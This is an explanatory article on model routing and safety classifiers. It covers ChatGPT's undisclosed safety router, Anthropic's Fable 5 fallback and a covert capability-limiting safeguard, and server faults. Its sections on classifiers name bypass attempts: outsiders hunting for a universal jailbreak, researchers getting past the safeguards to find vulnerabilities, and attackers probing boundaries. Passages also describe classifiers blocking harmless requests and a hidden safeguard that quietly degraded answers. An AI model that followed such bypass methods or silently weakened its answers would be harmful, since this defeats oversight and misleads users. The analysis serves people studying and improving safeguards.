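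Users noticed the rerouting before OpenAI told them it had started. On September 27, an X user published evidence that ChatGPT was passing some messages to an unannounced model, gpt-5-chat-safety. The next day, an anonymous user examined 48 exchanges in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025). Technical data attached to the answers showed which model had responded and that ChatGPT had switched models automatically.

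Many of the switched messages were harmless. The selected model answered when the user wrote "Distil that last reply for me", but the safety model answered when the user wrote "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me", using their name for the chatbot. Lex concluded that affection and questions about the chatbot's persona triggered the router, as well as distress. The two messages are some evidence for this, but they come from a single user's chats, and the conversation before each one may also have affected the routing. They show that innocuous messages could trigger a switch, but not how often this happened across ChatGPT. The Decoder reported that the router also appeared to send prompts that might be asking for something illegal to another model, gpt-5-a-t-mini.

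Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety routing system. He wrote that ChatGPT might switch models for "sensitive and emotional topics", deciding message by message, and that each switch was temporary (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. "Sensitive and emotional" covers much more than "acute distress", the phrase in the September 2 notice, so that notice had prepared users for the override but not for how broadly it would apply.

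Frequent false alarms are to be expected from a detector of rare events. OpenAI later estimated that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent. Suppose a router catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. Out of a million messages, it correctly switches 400 and wrongly switches 9,995, so about 96% of the switches are mistakes. The real router covers more topics and its error rates may be quite different, but even a good one could annoy many more people than it protects. Whether that is acceptable depends on how badly a needless switch affects the user.

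The switching was a serious problem for some subscribers, who had paid for a particular model and could not turn the switching off. Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching*, quoted one who called the model menu "basically UI theater". Lex added that undisclosed switching might count as a deceptive trade practice under Australian consumer law, and that OpenAI, in its explanation, implicitly labeled people who had only been affectionate as potential crisis cases.

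The case for overriding a user's choice of model is strongest when someone is in danger. A person in crisis may prefer the model that agrees most readily, and earlier that year an update had made GPT-4o flattering enough to affirm destructive emotions. Reece (2025), a blogger, welcomed the plan when OpenAI announced it and regretted that the safeguard hadn't been in place earlier. This argument supports switching models without consent in an emergency, but gives little support for switching when a user has just thanked a chatbot by name.

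The complaint about disclosure is harder to answer. Because ChatGPT switched message by message, a user who wanted to know which model had answered would have had to ask after every reply. A visible label would have fit Altman's August promise better. It could conceivably make a distressed person feel watched, but a neutral label naming the model on every answer would avoid singling anyone out.

### Calculating the failure rate of a routed system

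Consider a set of sensitive prompts on which the default model answers unsafely 6% of the time and a more careful model 1% of the time. Let *r* be the share of these prompts that the router catches and sends to the careful model. If the prompts it misses are no harder or easier than the ones it catches, the system's unsafe rate is

*U* = *r* × 1% + (1 − *r*) × 6%.

| Router | Calculation | Unsafe answers |
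|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% | 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% | 2.0% |
| Catches 50% | 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 6% | 3.5% |
| Broken, catches none | 0 × 1% + 1 × 6% | 6.0% |

Every row has the same two models, so separate tests of them, however extensive, establish only that the system's rate lies between 1% and 6%. To narrow that range, an evaluator needs the router's error rate on the same prompts. The router's accuracy on ordinary traffic is not enough, because a router could be right about nearly all messages and still miss half of the rare sensitive ones.

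Even the catch rate isn't enough to predict how often the system gives unsafe answers if the router tends to miss the most difficult prompts. Suppose that, of 1,000 sensitive prompts, 800 are direct ("I want to hurt myself") and 200 are indirect (a question about medicine doses after several gloomy messages). The default model fails on 3% of the direct prompts and 18% of the indirect ones, which still averages 6%, and the careful model fails on 1% of both. A router that catches all the direct prompts and misses all the indirect ones has a catch rate of 80%, and the system gives 8 unsafe answers through the careful model and 36 through the default model, a rate of 4.4%. A router that catches every indirect prompt and 600 of the direct ones also has a catch rate of 80%, but the system's rate of unsafe answers is 1.4%.

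The pessimistic version seems more realistic, since a router may well miss the risk in the same prompts that a model does. In later work on self-harm and threats to others, OpenAI acknowledged that signals of danger can be spread across messages or hidden in ordinary conversation. The safest way to measure the system's rate is to send the test prompts through the router as a user would and grade the responses.

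### What OpenAI measured

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on October 27, 2025, OpenAI estimated that answers falling short of its guidelines had become 65% to 80% less frequent across several mental health topics. Routing was only one of the changes. OpenAI had also updated the default model on October 3 to recognize distress better, expanded access to crisis hotlines, and added reminders to take breaks. OpenAI states that the 65% reduction for self-harm and suicide covers the improved model and the additional safeguards together.

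The model update alone could account for reductions of this size. OpenAI tested the old and new versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations per topic. The share of answers that fell short dropped from 73% to 8% on mental health emergencies (an 89% reduction), from 23% to 9% on self-harm and suicide (61%), and from 50% to 3% on emotional reliance (94%). The test conversations were much harder than typical traffic, so these percentages can't be applied directly to it, but they are large enough that the router can't confidently be credited with any of the improvement.

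A comparison with GPT-4o is more relevant, because many of the users who objected to safety routing had chosen that model. Clinicians judged that the new GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. As an illustration, if a router had moved 80% of such conversations to a model as good as the new GPT-5, and the ones it missed were typical, undesired answers would have fallen by about 42%. OpenAI discussed the tradeoff between missed cases and false alarms in a footnote, but gave no figure for either. The clinicians also agreed with one another about which answers were acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

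Improving the default model makes the router less important. In the earlier example, a router that catches 80% of sensitive prompts lowers the unsafe rate by 4 points, from 6% to 2%. If training first lowers the default model's unsafe rate to 2%, the same router reduces it by only 0.8 points, and a broken router does much less damage. OpenAI could measure how much the router helps by replaying recorded conversations through both models and grading the answers, without withholding a safeguard from anyone in distress.

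### Routing in late 2026

OpenAI had planned from the start to merge GPT-5's parts into a single model, and some of the routing decision soon moved into the weights. In *GPT-5.1 system card addendum*, Willison noted that GPT-5.1 Instant could decide when to think before answering, while a separate Auto mode still chose between Instant and Thinking. Willison found this more confusing than the original arrangement. Moving the decision about whether to think into the model does help evaluators, because testing the model by itself then includes that decision.

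Cost and speed also led OpenAI to cut back on automatic routing. On December 11, 2025, it stopped automatically switching users of the free plan and Go, the cheapest paid plan, to reasoning models, and made GPT-5.2 Instant their default. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a brief news summary, reports that the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, but had also reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users because people preferred quick answers.

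Subscribers on the Plus and Pro plans kept automatic switching until September 14, 2026, when OpenAI retired it for them too. They now use a slider to set how much ChatGPT thinks. When they select GPT-6, every level from Instant to Extra High uses GPT-6 Sol with a different reasoning effort, and only the Pro level uses another model, GPT-6 Astra. Free and Go users have a Think button, which also keeps them on the same model. In ChatGPT Business, a setting called Higher intelligence still lets ChatGPT add thinking automatically while Instant is selected.

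ChatGPT still makes some choices automatically. Since April 2026, it has given quick responses to common factual questions when it has a high-confidence answer ready, without using the person's memory or past chats. Users can turn off these "Fast answers". GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026) describes a router for its coding assistant that chooses among Anthropic and OpenAI models based on the complexity of the request and which models are available at that moment, so the same question can go to a different company's model at busy times.

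Safety switching has outlasted both the rest of ChatGPT's original router and GPT-4o, which OpenAI scheduled for retirement from the app in February 2026. When OpenAI ended automatic thinking for Plus and Pro users in September, it said that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes". OpenAI didn't specify in the notice which topics trigger a switch or which model takes over, so a subscriber who selects GPT-6 Sol today can't tell from it which model will answer a message about self-harm.

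## Safety classifiers, fallback models and concealed safeguards

Anthropic has been more open than OpenAI about switching models for safety. For its Claude Fable models, it has named the topics that trigger a switch, the models that take over and roughly how often switches happen. In June 2026 Anthropic also launched a safeguard that users could not see, and dropped it within about two days.

### How a classifier reaches a decision

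A safety classifier reads text and scores how likely it is to belong to a restricted category, such as help with a cyberattack. If the score is above a threshold, software blocks the request or sends it to another model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the Fable classifiers check everything the model reads, including memory, search results and files, so an attachment can trigger a block even if the user typed nothing suspicious.

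Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company builds a safety classifier. Staff write a set of rules, called the classifier's constitution, that separates restricted from permitted content. They then use these rules to produce training examples, train the classifier on them and test it.

A harmless request can trigger such a classifier by mistake, as when it classifies a student's question about cell division as weapons research. A harmless request can also trigger it because the rules cover that request on purpose. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, so a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question. Better training can fix the misclassification, but it can't help the vaccine researcher, because the text doesn't show who is asking.

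Anthropic also blocks some requests that it thinks are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests the "safety margin" and says the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin reduces the number of harmful requests that get through. It also limits the harm from some jailbreaks, because a person who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only material from the margin, which was unlikely to do harm.

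### Why most alarms are false

Like ChatGPT's safety router, a misuse classifier raises many false alarms because the requests it is meant to catch are rare. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it correctly flags 99 and wrongly flags 9,999, so only about 1 flag in 100 is correct.

In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *t* the share of harmful requests caught and *f* the share of harmless requests flagged, then

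share of flags that are correct = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When harm is this rare, the share of flags that are correct depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate, *f*. Raising the detection rate, *t*, from 99% to 100% hardly changes that share. For half of the flags to be correct, *f* would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

Moving the threshold changes *t* and *f* together. The next table assumes that the scores of harmless and harmful requests follow two bell curves of equal width, placed so that the middle row matches the example. The counts are for 100 million requests, 10,000 of them harmful.

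| Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Harmful requests missed | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.87% | 4,999,500 | 13 | 1 in 500 |
| 1% | 99% | 999,900 | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.1% | 94.1% | 99,990 | 590 | 1 in 12 |

Going from the middle row to the top row stops 87 more harmful requests and adds about 4 million false alarms, or roughly 46,000 for each additional harmful request stopped. That would be absurd for rude jokes but might be sensible for help with a pathogen. If a missed harmful request does damage *L* and a needless block does damage *c*, a company minimizes the expected total damage by blocking whenever the probability that a request is harmful is above *c*/(*c* + *L*). If *L* is a million times *c*, that means blocking any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful.

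Fallback affects both sides of this calculation. It makes *c* smaller because the user still gets an answer from the older model, which Anthropic described as a far better experience than a refusal. This is a reason to set the threshold lower than if every flag led to a refusal. But fallback also makes a correct flag less valuable, because a malicious user gets an answer from the older model too. The flag prevents only the extra damage that the stronger model could have done.

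The arithmetic treats each request as a separate event, but a determined attacker who fails will reword the request and try again. A 99% catch rate on ordinary harmful requests is therefore a poor guide to how well the safeguards would stop such an attacker, and developers need separate tests with people who are trying to get past them.

### One set of weights, two products

Anthropic calls Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 "two configurations of a new large language model". It offered Fable 5 to everyone, and Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to the vetted companies in Project Glasswing, a program that gives strong models to people who defend important software. Anthropic also planned a third configuration for a small number of life scientists, with the cybersecurity safeguards but without the biology and chemistry ones.

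At launch, Fable 5's new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation* (using one model's output to train a competing model). In the Claude apps, a notice told the user whenever Opus 4.8 had taken over. The biology classifier was so broad that if someone asked Fable 5 in June about taking ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets, Opus 4.8 may well have answered.

The evidence that the cybersecurity classifiers worked was fairly strong. When Anthropic ran hacking tasks on Fable 5 with flagged requests blocked outright, the model made no progress on any task, though nobody tried to evade the classifiers in that test. In a bug bounty, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to evade them without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief first round of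 testing.

Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions had no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5. The session rate is hard to compare with the false-alarm rates above because a session can contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests, each with an independent 0.25% chance of being flagged, about 4.9% of sessions would contain a flag. With a 1% chance per request, about 18% would.

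The rate of switching also varies widely around the average, depending on the kind of work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 programming tasks that a model carries out through a computer's command line, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safeguard and continued on Opus 4.8. A systems programmer might see a switch every day, while a novelist might use Fable 5 for months without seeing one.

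A false alarm can also affect later answers. In the Claude apps, the conversation stays on the Opus model after a switch until the user changes it back, whereas ChatGPT's safety router was supposed to switch models for only one message. In the developer API, where fallback is optional, a flagged request may get a refusal instead of a weaker answer.

### What a fallback model does to capability and safety

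The Terminal-Bench scores give an idea of how much switching lowers performance. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. If the attempts that switched had performed like average Opus 4.8 attempts, Fable 5 would have scored about 1.1 points below Mythos 5 (20.9% of the 5.3-point gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8), but it scored 3.7 points below. The tasks that triggered the classifiers may have been especially hard for Opus 4.8, or taking over a half-finished task may itself lower performance. With a few hundred attempts per model, chance could also explain much of the difference. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairs to real software, Fable 5 scored 80% and Mythos 5 80.3%, so performance barely drops where the classifiers rarely trigger.

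A user who misses the notice may think the model itself has become weaker. In the blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the programmer paddo (2026) recalls that people thought Fable 5 had become dumber in July. An outside benchmarking firm then found that the weights were unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. For Fable 5.1, released on September 1, Anthropic put both configurations in one benchmark table. According to paddo, the safeguards lowered the model's Terminal-Bench score by 5.1 points, on tasks unrelated to attacks.

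These are all losses of capability, but the safety of the arrangement depends on how much harm the fallback model can do. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, since Opus 4.8 is the model that answers. That is reassuring only to the extent that Opus 4.8 is safe to offer. According to paddo, every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1 happened on the fallback model. So a safety claim about Fable has to cover the weights of at least two models, and replacing the fallback model changes the system even if Fable stays the same.

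### How the safeguards changed after launch

The name Claude Fable 5 covered several different systems within two months.

| Date in 2026 | Change to Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch, with visible fallback in three areas and hidden limits on frontier AI development |
| June 10–11 | Anthropic announces visible fallback for AI development too |
| June 12 | Anthropic suspends all access after a US government order |
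| July 1 | Access returns, with a stricter cybersecurity classifier |
| August 6 | Anthropic narrows the biology classifier on its own services |

The suspension began with a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code to demonstrate the flaw. The US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone. In its own tests, Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration.

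Anthropic trained a stricter classifier anyway, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. If Anthropic is right that the bypass revealed nothing dangerous, the stricter classifier added little direct protection. The change may still have been worthwhile for the company if it helped bring the model back.

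In August, Anthropic made its biology classifier less restrictive. It rewrote the rules to describe permitted uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. In its testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 could now answer most everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, and give clinicians more help. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

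The 85% figure covers only fallbacks, so it doesn't show how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. A company could get the same fall by raising the threshold, but the classifier would then miss more harmful requests, as in the bottom row of the earlier table. A classifier that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones can reduce false alarms without missing more. Anthropic credited the improvement to better discrimination and reported that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. It published neither the false-alarm rate nor the miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much safety, if any, it traded away. My guess is not much, because the launch version blocked so much plainly harmless content, but I have no measurements of the new version to confirm this.

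Anthropic updated the classifier in its own apps and developer platform on August 6, with Amazon Bedrock, Claude Platform on AWS, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry to follow later. Anthropic's help page still listed those four platforms as awaiting the update after Fable 5.2 was released in November, so either the page was out of date or some customers had waited more than three months. During the gap, a doctor using the Claude app and a doctor at a hospital that bought Fable 5 through Google could ask Fable 5 the same question and get answers from different models.

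Anthropic kept the basic arrangement in later versions. When Fable 5.1 became generally available, Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) again describes one model underlying both. Fable 5.2 has the strong safeguards, and organizations can apply for Mythos 5.2 through separate verification programs for cybersecurity and life sciences.

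By then Anthropic had extended fallback to its Opus models, as the company explains in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5 or Opus 5.5*. The table shows which model takes over when a classifier flags a request.

| Selected model | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Frontier AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
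| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback |

Opus 5 can serve as the fallback for biology requests because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 at long research projects that could lead to serious risk. The software blocks attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning rather than sending them to a fallback model. Anthropic is also refining the Opus safeguards by considering "account trust signals". This could reduce false alarms, but an evaluator's account and a stranger's might then get different treatment for identical words.

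### OpenAI's cybersecurity rerouting

OpenAI used a similar design in February 2026, four months before Fable 5, when it released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. It rerouted requests it flagged as a cybersecurity risk to the less capable GPT-5.2. A bug reportedly made the system flag more requests than OpenAI intended, so some programmers doing ordinary work were moved to the older model. Like the stricter Fable classifier in July, the bug made answers worse but not more dangerous.

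Programmers notice and complain when a classifier wrongly moves them to a weaker model. A bug that let risky requests stay on the stronger model would probably produce no complaints. The public record of classifier failures is therefore likely to overrepresent overblocking relative to underblocking.

OpenAI also ran a trusted-access program, through which security professionals could verify their identity and get fuller use of the model. Verification adds information that isn't in the request, so it helps where a better classifier can't. Harmful requests should be rarer among verified defenders than among everyone who asks about exploits, so a flag on a defender's request is even more likely to be a mistake.

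Anthropic gives the less restricted version of Fable its own name, Mythos, while OpenAI kept one model name for verified and unverified users. But Anthropic doesn't always use a separate name, and organizations in its cybersecurity program can use Opus 5 with fewer restrictions under its usual name.

### The safeguards that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with a fourth restriction, on *frontier LLM development*, which means building the most advanced language models. Anthropic's examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), infrastructure for training across many machines, and the design of specialized chips. Anthropic worried that the model could speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, but it was uncertain how serious that risk was.

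This restriction had no notice and no fallback. Fable 5 would keep answering, but less effectively. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the relevant paragraph of the 319-page system card, which named three possible methods:

- *Prompt modification* changes the text that reaches the model.
- *Steering vectors* are sets of numbers that software adds to the model's internal calculations while it runs, to push its behavior in some direction.
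- *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* trains a small number of parameters, often extra ones attached to the model, and leaves the rest alone.

The card offered these as examples, so it isn't clear which of them Anthropic used. The third would make it harder to distinguish weights from configuration. If software adds a few extra trained weights to the model for certain requests only, those requests are answered with a different set of weights, even though the original ones haven't changed.

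Anthropic estimated that the interventions would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If the affected organizations made up 0.1% of all organizations and sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would be affected. They probably sent much more than average, which would make the share lower. The estimate came from Anthropic alone, and many people on social media insisted that the true rate must be higher. Users could not check the rate because the interventions were invisible.

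The backlash began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that by June 10 the company had decided to make the restriction visible. A spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right." Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests did, and the developer API would include a reason for the refusal in its response.

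On June 11, Anthropic revised the system card to match. The new version still has June 9 on its cover, but its changelog records the replacement. It describes the visible safeguard, and the original wording survives mainly in quotations by Willison and others. The revised card still reports that early prototypes of the original safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, along with what Anthropic called apparent distress. The version Anthropic launched did not increase the signs of distress. The prototypes are evidence that interventions of this kind can disrupt a model's reasoning in ways their designers did not intend.

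### The argument over concealment

Anthropic apologized but defended its original reasoning. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. It said an invisible safeguard can be narrower, which let it release Fable 5 quickly with very few false positives. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who opposed the policy, explained this logic more fully in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card* (2026). Each visible downgrade helps an attacker locate the boundary, so the company has to block a much wider area, which hurts ordinary users.

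On this view, concealment was the considerate choice because it spared nearly everyone, and Anthropic had disclosed the policy in the system card but hid whether it applied to any particular answer.

Users need that information, however. Suppose Fable 5 gives a poor answer to 5% of questions for ordinary reasons, and that every answer affected by the hidden safeguard is also poor. For the average user, the safeguard would cause only about 0.6% of poor answers. At an organization where it affected 30% of requests, it would cause about nine in ten. An engineer who gets a poor answer about training infrastructure can't tell which case applies, and may spend days looking for a mistake in the wrong place. Mowshowitz argued that suspicion would extend well beyond the answers the safeguard affected, and that a visible downgrade triggered ten times as often would have been less disruptive.

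Concealment also makes testing unreliable. An outside evaluator measuring how well Fable 5 could do AI research might have received answers weakened by the interventions and concluded that the model was less capable than it was. With visible fallback, the evaluator can at least count the switches, as Anthropic did on Terminal-Bench.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, asked in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier for AI research, as it did in the other areas. This is a good question, because Anthropic evidently found visibility acceptable for biological weapons, where the danger is greater. Anthropic could answer that the greater danger justified the many false alarms in biology, and that a less certain risk did not justify so many. That answer is coherent, but it means misleading a few users to avoid inconveniencing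 many.

Anthropic had other defenses against probing. It keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests, so anyone who repeatedly tests the boundary leaves a record. Its current rules also charge users for some requests that a classifier refuses before any output, which Anthropic says is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. These measures don't make probing impossible, but they make it riskier or more expensive without deceiving anyone about an answer.

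Mowshowitz pointed out that every AI company already weakens some answers invisibly, for instance through training that discourages sexual or violent content. Users have therefore never had complete transparency. But outsiders can discover a tendency that training builds into the model for everyone by testing the model, whereas software that singles out certain requests at runtime may affect a user's own work without ever activating in a test.

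Many critics objected to the restriction itself, and making the fallback visible did not address that objection. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led work on an AI scientist at Anthropic, worried about the effect on researchers who develop AI for cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the "secret sabotage" had strengthened the argument that companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic could legitimately keep its product from helping competitors, provided it did so openly.

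Later evidence partly supports the critics of concealment. When Anthropic reversed the policy, it warned that users might see more false positives. But as of September 2026, its help page lists frontier AI development among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates, along with biology and distillation. Anthropic gives no figures, and a low rate is easier to reach for a narrow category than for a broad one. Still, within about three months the company had a visible safeguard that it considered relatively precise, which suggests that concealment mainly saved time before the launch. Lambert praised the quick reversal but said it did not fully restore the trust that Anthropic had broken.

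## Feature flags, server faults and staged rollouts

When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, the change reached its own apps first and the cloud hosts later. Companies release most changes to AI products gradually, partly to catch mistakes before they reach every user. Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed accounts of mistakes they did not catch in time. Most of Anthropic's mistakes made answers worse without making them dangerous, but one feature flag turned off biological-weapons classifiers for eleven months.

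### How a change reaches users

When engineers use a feature flag to release a change to 5% of users, software typically converts each account's ID into a number from 0 to 99 and turns the change on for numbers below 5. Each user then stays in the same group from day to day, and engineers can raise the cutoff to 20 or drop it to 0 at any time.

The first small group to get a change is called the *canary group*, after the birds that coal miners carried to warn them of gas. Engineers watch this group for crashes, errors and slow responses. A *soak period* is the minimum time a change must spend at one stage before moving to the next. In an *A/B test*, software randomly assigns users to the old version or the new one, and the company compares the two groups' averages on measures such as thumbs-up ratings. *Rollback* means restoring the previous version.

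| Method | Good at | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Feature flag | Turning off a bad change quickly | Faults that appear only under certain combinations of flags |
| Canary group | Catching crashes and common faults | Rare faults, and faults in code that the group never triggers |
| A/B test | Catching small average differences in whatever the company measures | Harms that it doesn't measure, including ones that users enjoy |
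| Soak period | Catching problems that take days to appear | Problems that nobody is looking for, however long the wait |
| Rollback | Ending a fault once someone has found it | Harm already done, and older faults that the new version had fixed |

Canary groups are especially bad at catching rare harms. If a change causes one dangerous answer in every 100,000 conversations, a canary group with 10,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of producing one. It would need about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance, and someone would still have to recognize the dangerous answer among them.

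A change can also pass through every stage of a rollout without running. Google Cloud had an outage in 2025 after it released new code region by region. According to the company's report, quoted by Willison, the code that failed never ran during the rollout because only a later policy change could trigger it. The new code also had no feature flag.

### Three server faults in August 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. In August and early September 2025, three overlapping faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic attributed the problems entirely to its infrastructure, and its postmortem describes lower-quality answers but no harmful ones.

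On August 5, a routing error began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version with a context window of one million tokens. (The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once.) The error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, the way Anthropic spreads requests across servers, accidentally sent many more ordinary requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

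About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. This is consistent with the 0.8% figure, which counts requests rather than users. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 messages would have about a 30% chance of at least one misrouted message. The messages were not independent, though, because Anthropic's routing is "sticky", meaning that once a request has gone to the wrong server, the follow-ups usually go there too. Some users could therefore have repeated problems while others noticed nothing.

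Misrouting was much rarer on the cloud hosts, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4 and finished rolling it out to its own platforms and Vertex AI on September 16. It was still rolling out the fix on Bedrock when it published the postmortem.

On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers in a way that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. The answer to an English question might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28, and Sonnet 4 until Anthropic rolled the change back on September 2. Anthropic then added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. These should catch stray Thai text, but they would probably miss a syntax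 error made of ordinary characters, such as a misplaced bracket.

**The compiler bug.** A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most likely token when the *temperature*, which controls how randomly tokens are chosen, was zero. Engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025, they removed the workaround and rewrote the sampling code to fix what they believed was the root cause, a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit calculations.

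But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in *approximate top-k*, a fast way to find the most likely tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (a batch is a group of requests that the chips process together). The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Claude Haiku 3.5 and found user reports consistent with it on Opus 3. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too. It then switched to an exact version of top-k and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

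The batch size is part of the configuration *c* and depends on how many other people are using the service. So *c* can change from one second to the next, even for a developer who has pinned a snapshot and never edits the prompt.

### Why Anthropic's checks missed the faults

Anthropic normally validates a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and spot checks, and deploys it to a canary group first. According to the postmortem, the evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If a stray token breaks a line of code, the model may respond to the error message by repairing the line, and so pass the benchmark task. The user still has to wait for the repair, which sometimes fails.

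Anthropic also said that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary from run to run even when nothing is wrong. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made it hard to find examples to reproduce. The three faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, which looked like random variation. Complaints spiked on August 29, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to that day's load-balancing change, which seemed routine.

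The load-balancing change is an awkward case for a canary test because it exposed many more people to an existing routing error. An engineer who checked only whether the new load balancer ran without crashing would have approved it. To catch the problem, the engineer would have had to compare how many short requests reached long-context servers before and after the change.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, better tools for investigating user feedback, and evaluations that run continuously on production systems. The production evaluations matter most for the routing error, because a test sent directly to a correctly configured server bypasses the faulty router.

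### How many requests it takes to find a small fault

Testing in production is necessary for finding such an error, but a small test would probably still miss it. Suppose, hypothetically, that a normal Sonnet 4 request fails 10% of the time and a misrouted one fails 30% of the time. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate is

0.992 × 10% + 0.008 × 30% = 10.16%.

The fault triples the failure rate for the requests it affects but raises the overall rate by only 0.16 percentage points. A production test with 500 tasks would include about four misrouted requests and, on average, less than one extra failure. Chance alone moves the number of failures in such a test up or down by about seven.

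To find out how many requests would be enough, let *p*₁ be the normal failure rate and *p*₂ the rate with the fault. Statisticians commonly ask for 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rates are equal, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. The number of requests needed in each group is then roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

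The constant 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and power. With *p*₁ = 10% and *p*₂ = 10.16%, *n* is about 556,000 requests in each group, or 1.1 million in all. If engineers instead compare requests by the type of server that handled them, the rates are 10% and 30%, and about 60 requests per group are enough.

| Share of requests misrouted | Overall failure rate | Needed per group, all traffic | Needed per group, by server type |
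|---|---|---|---|
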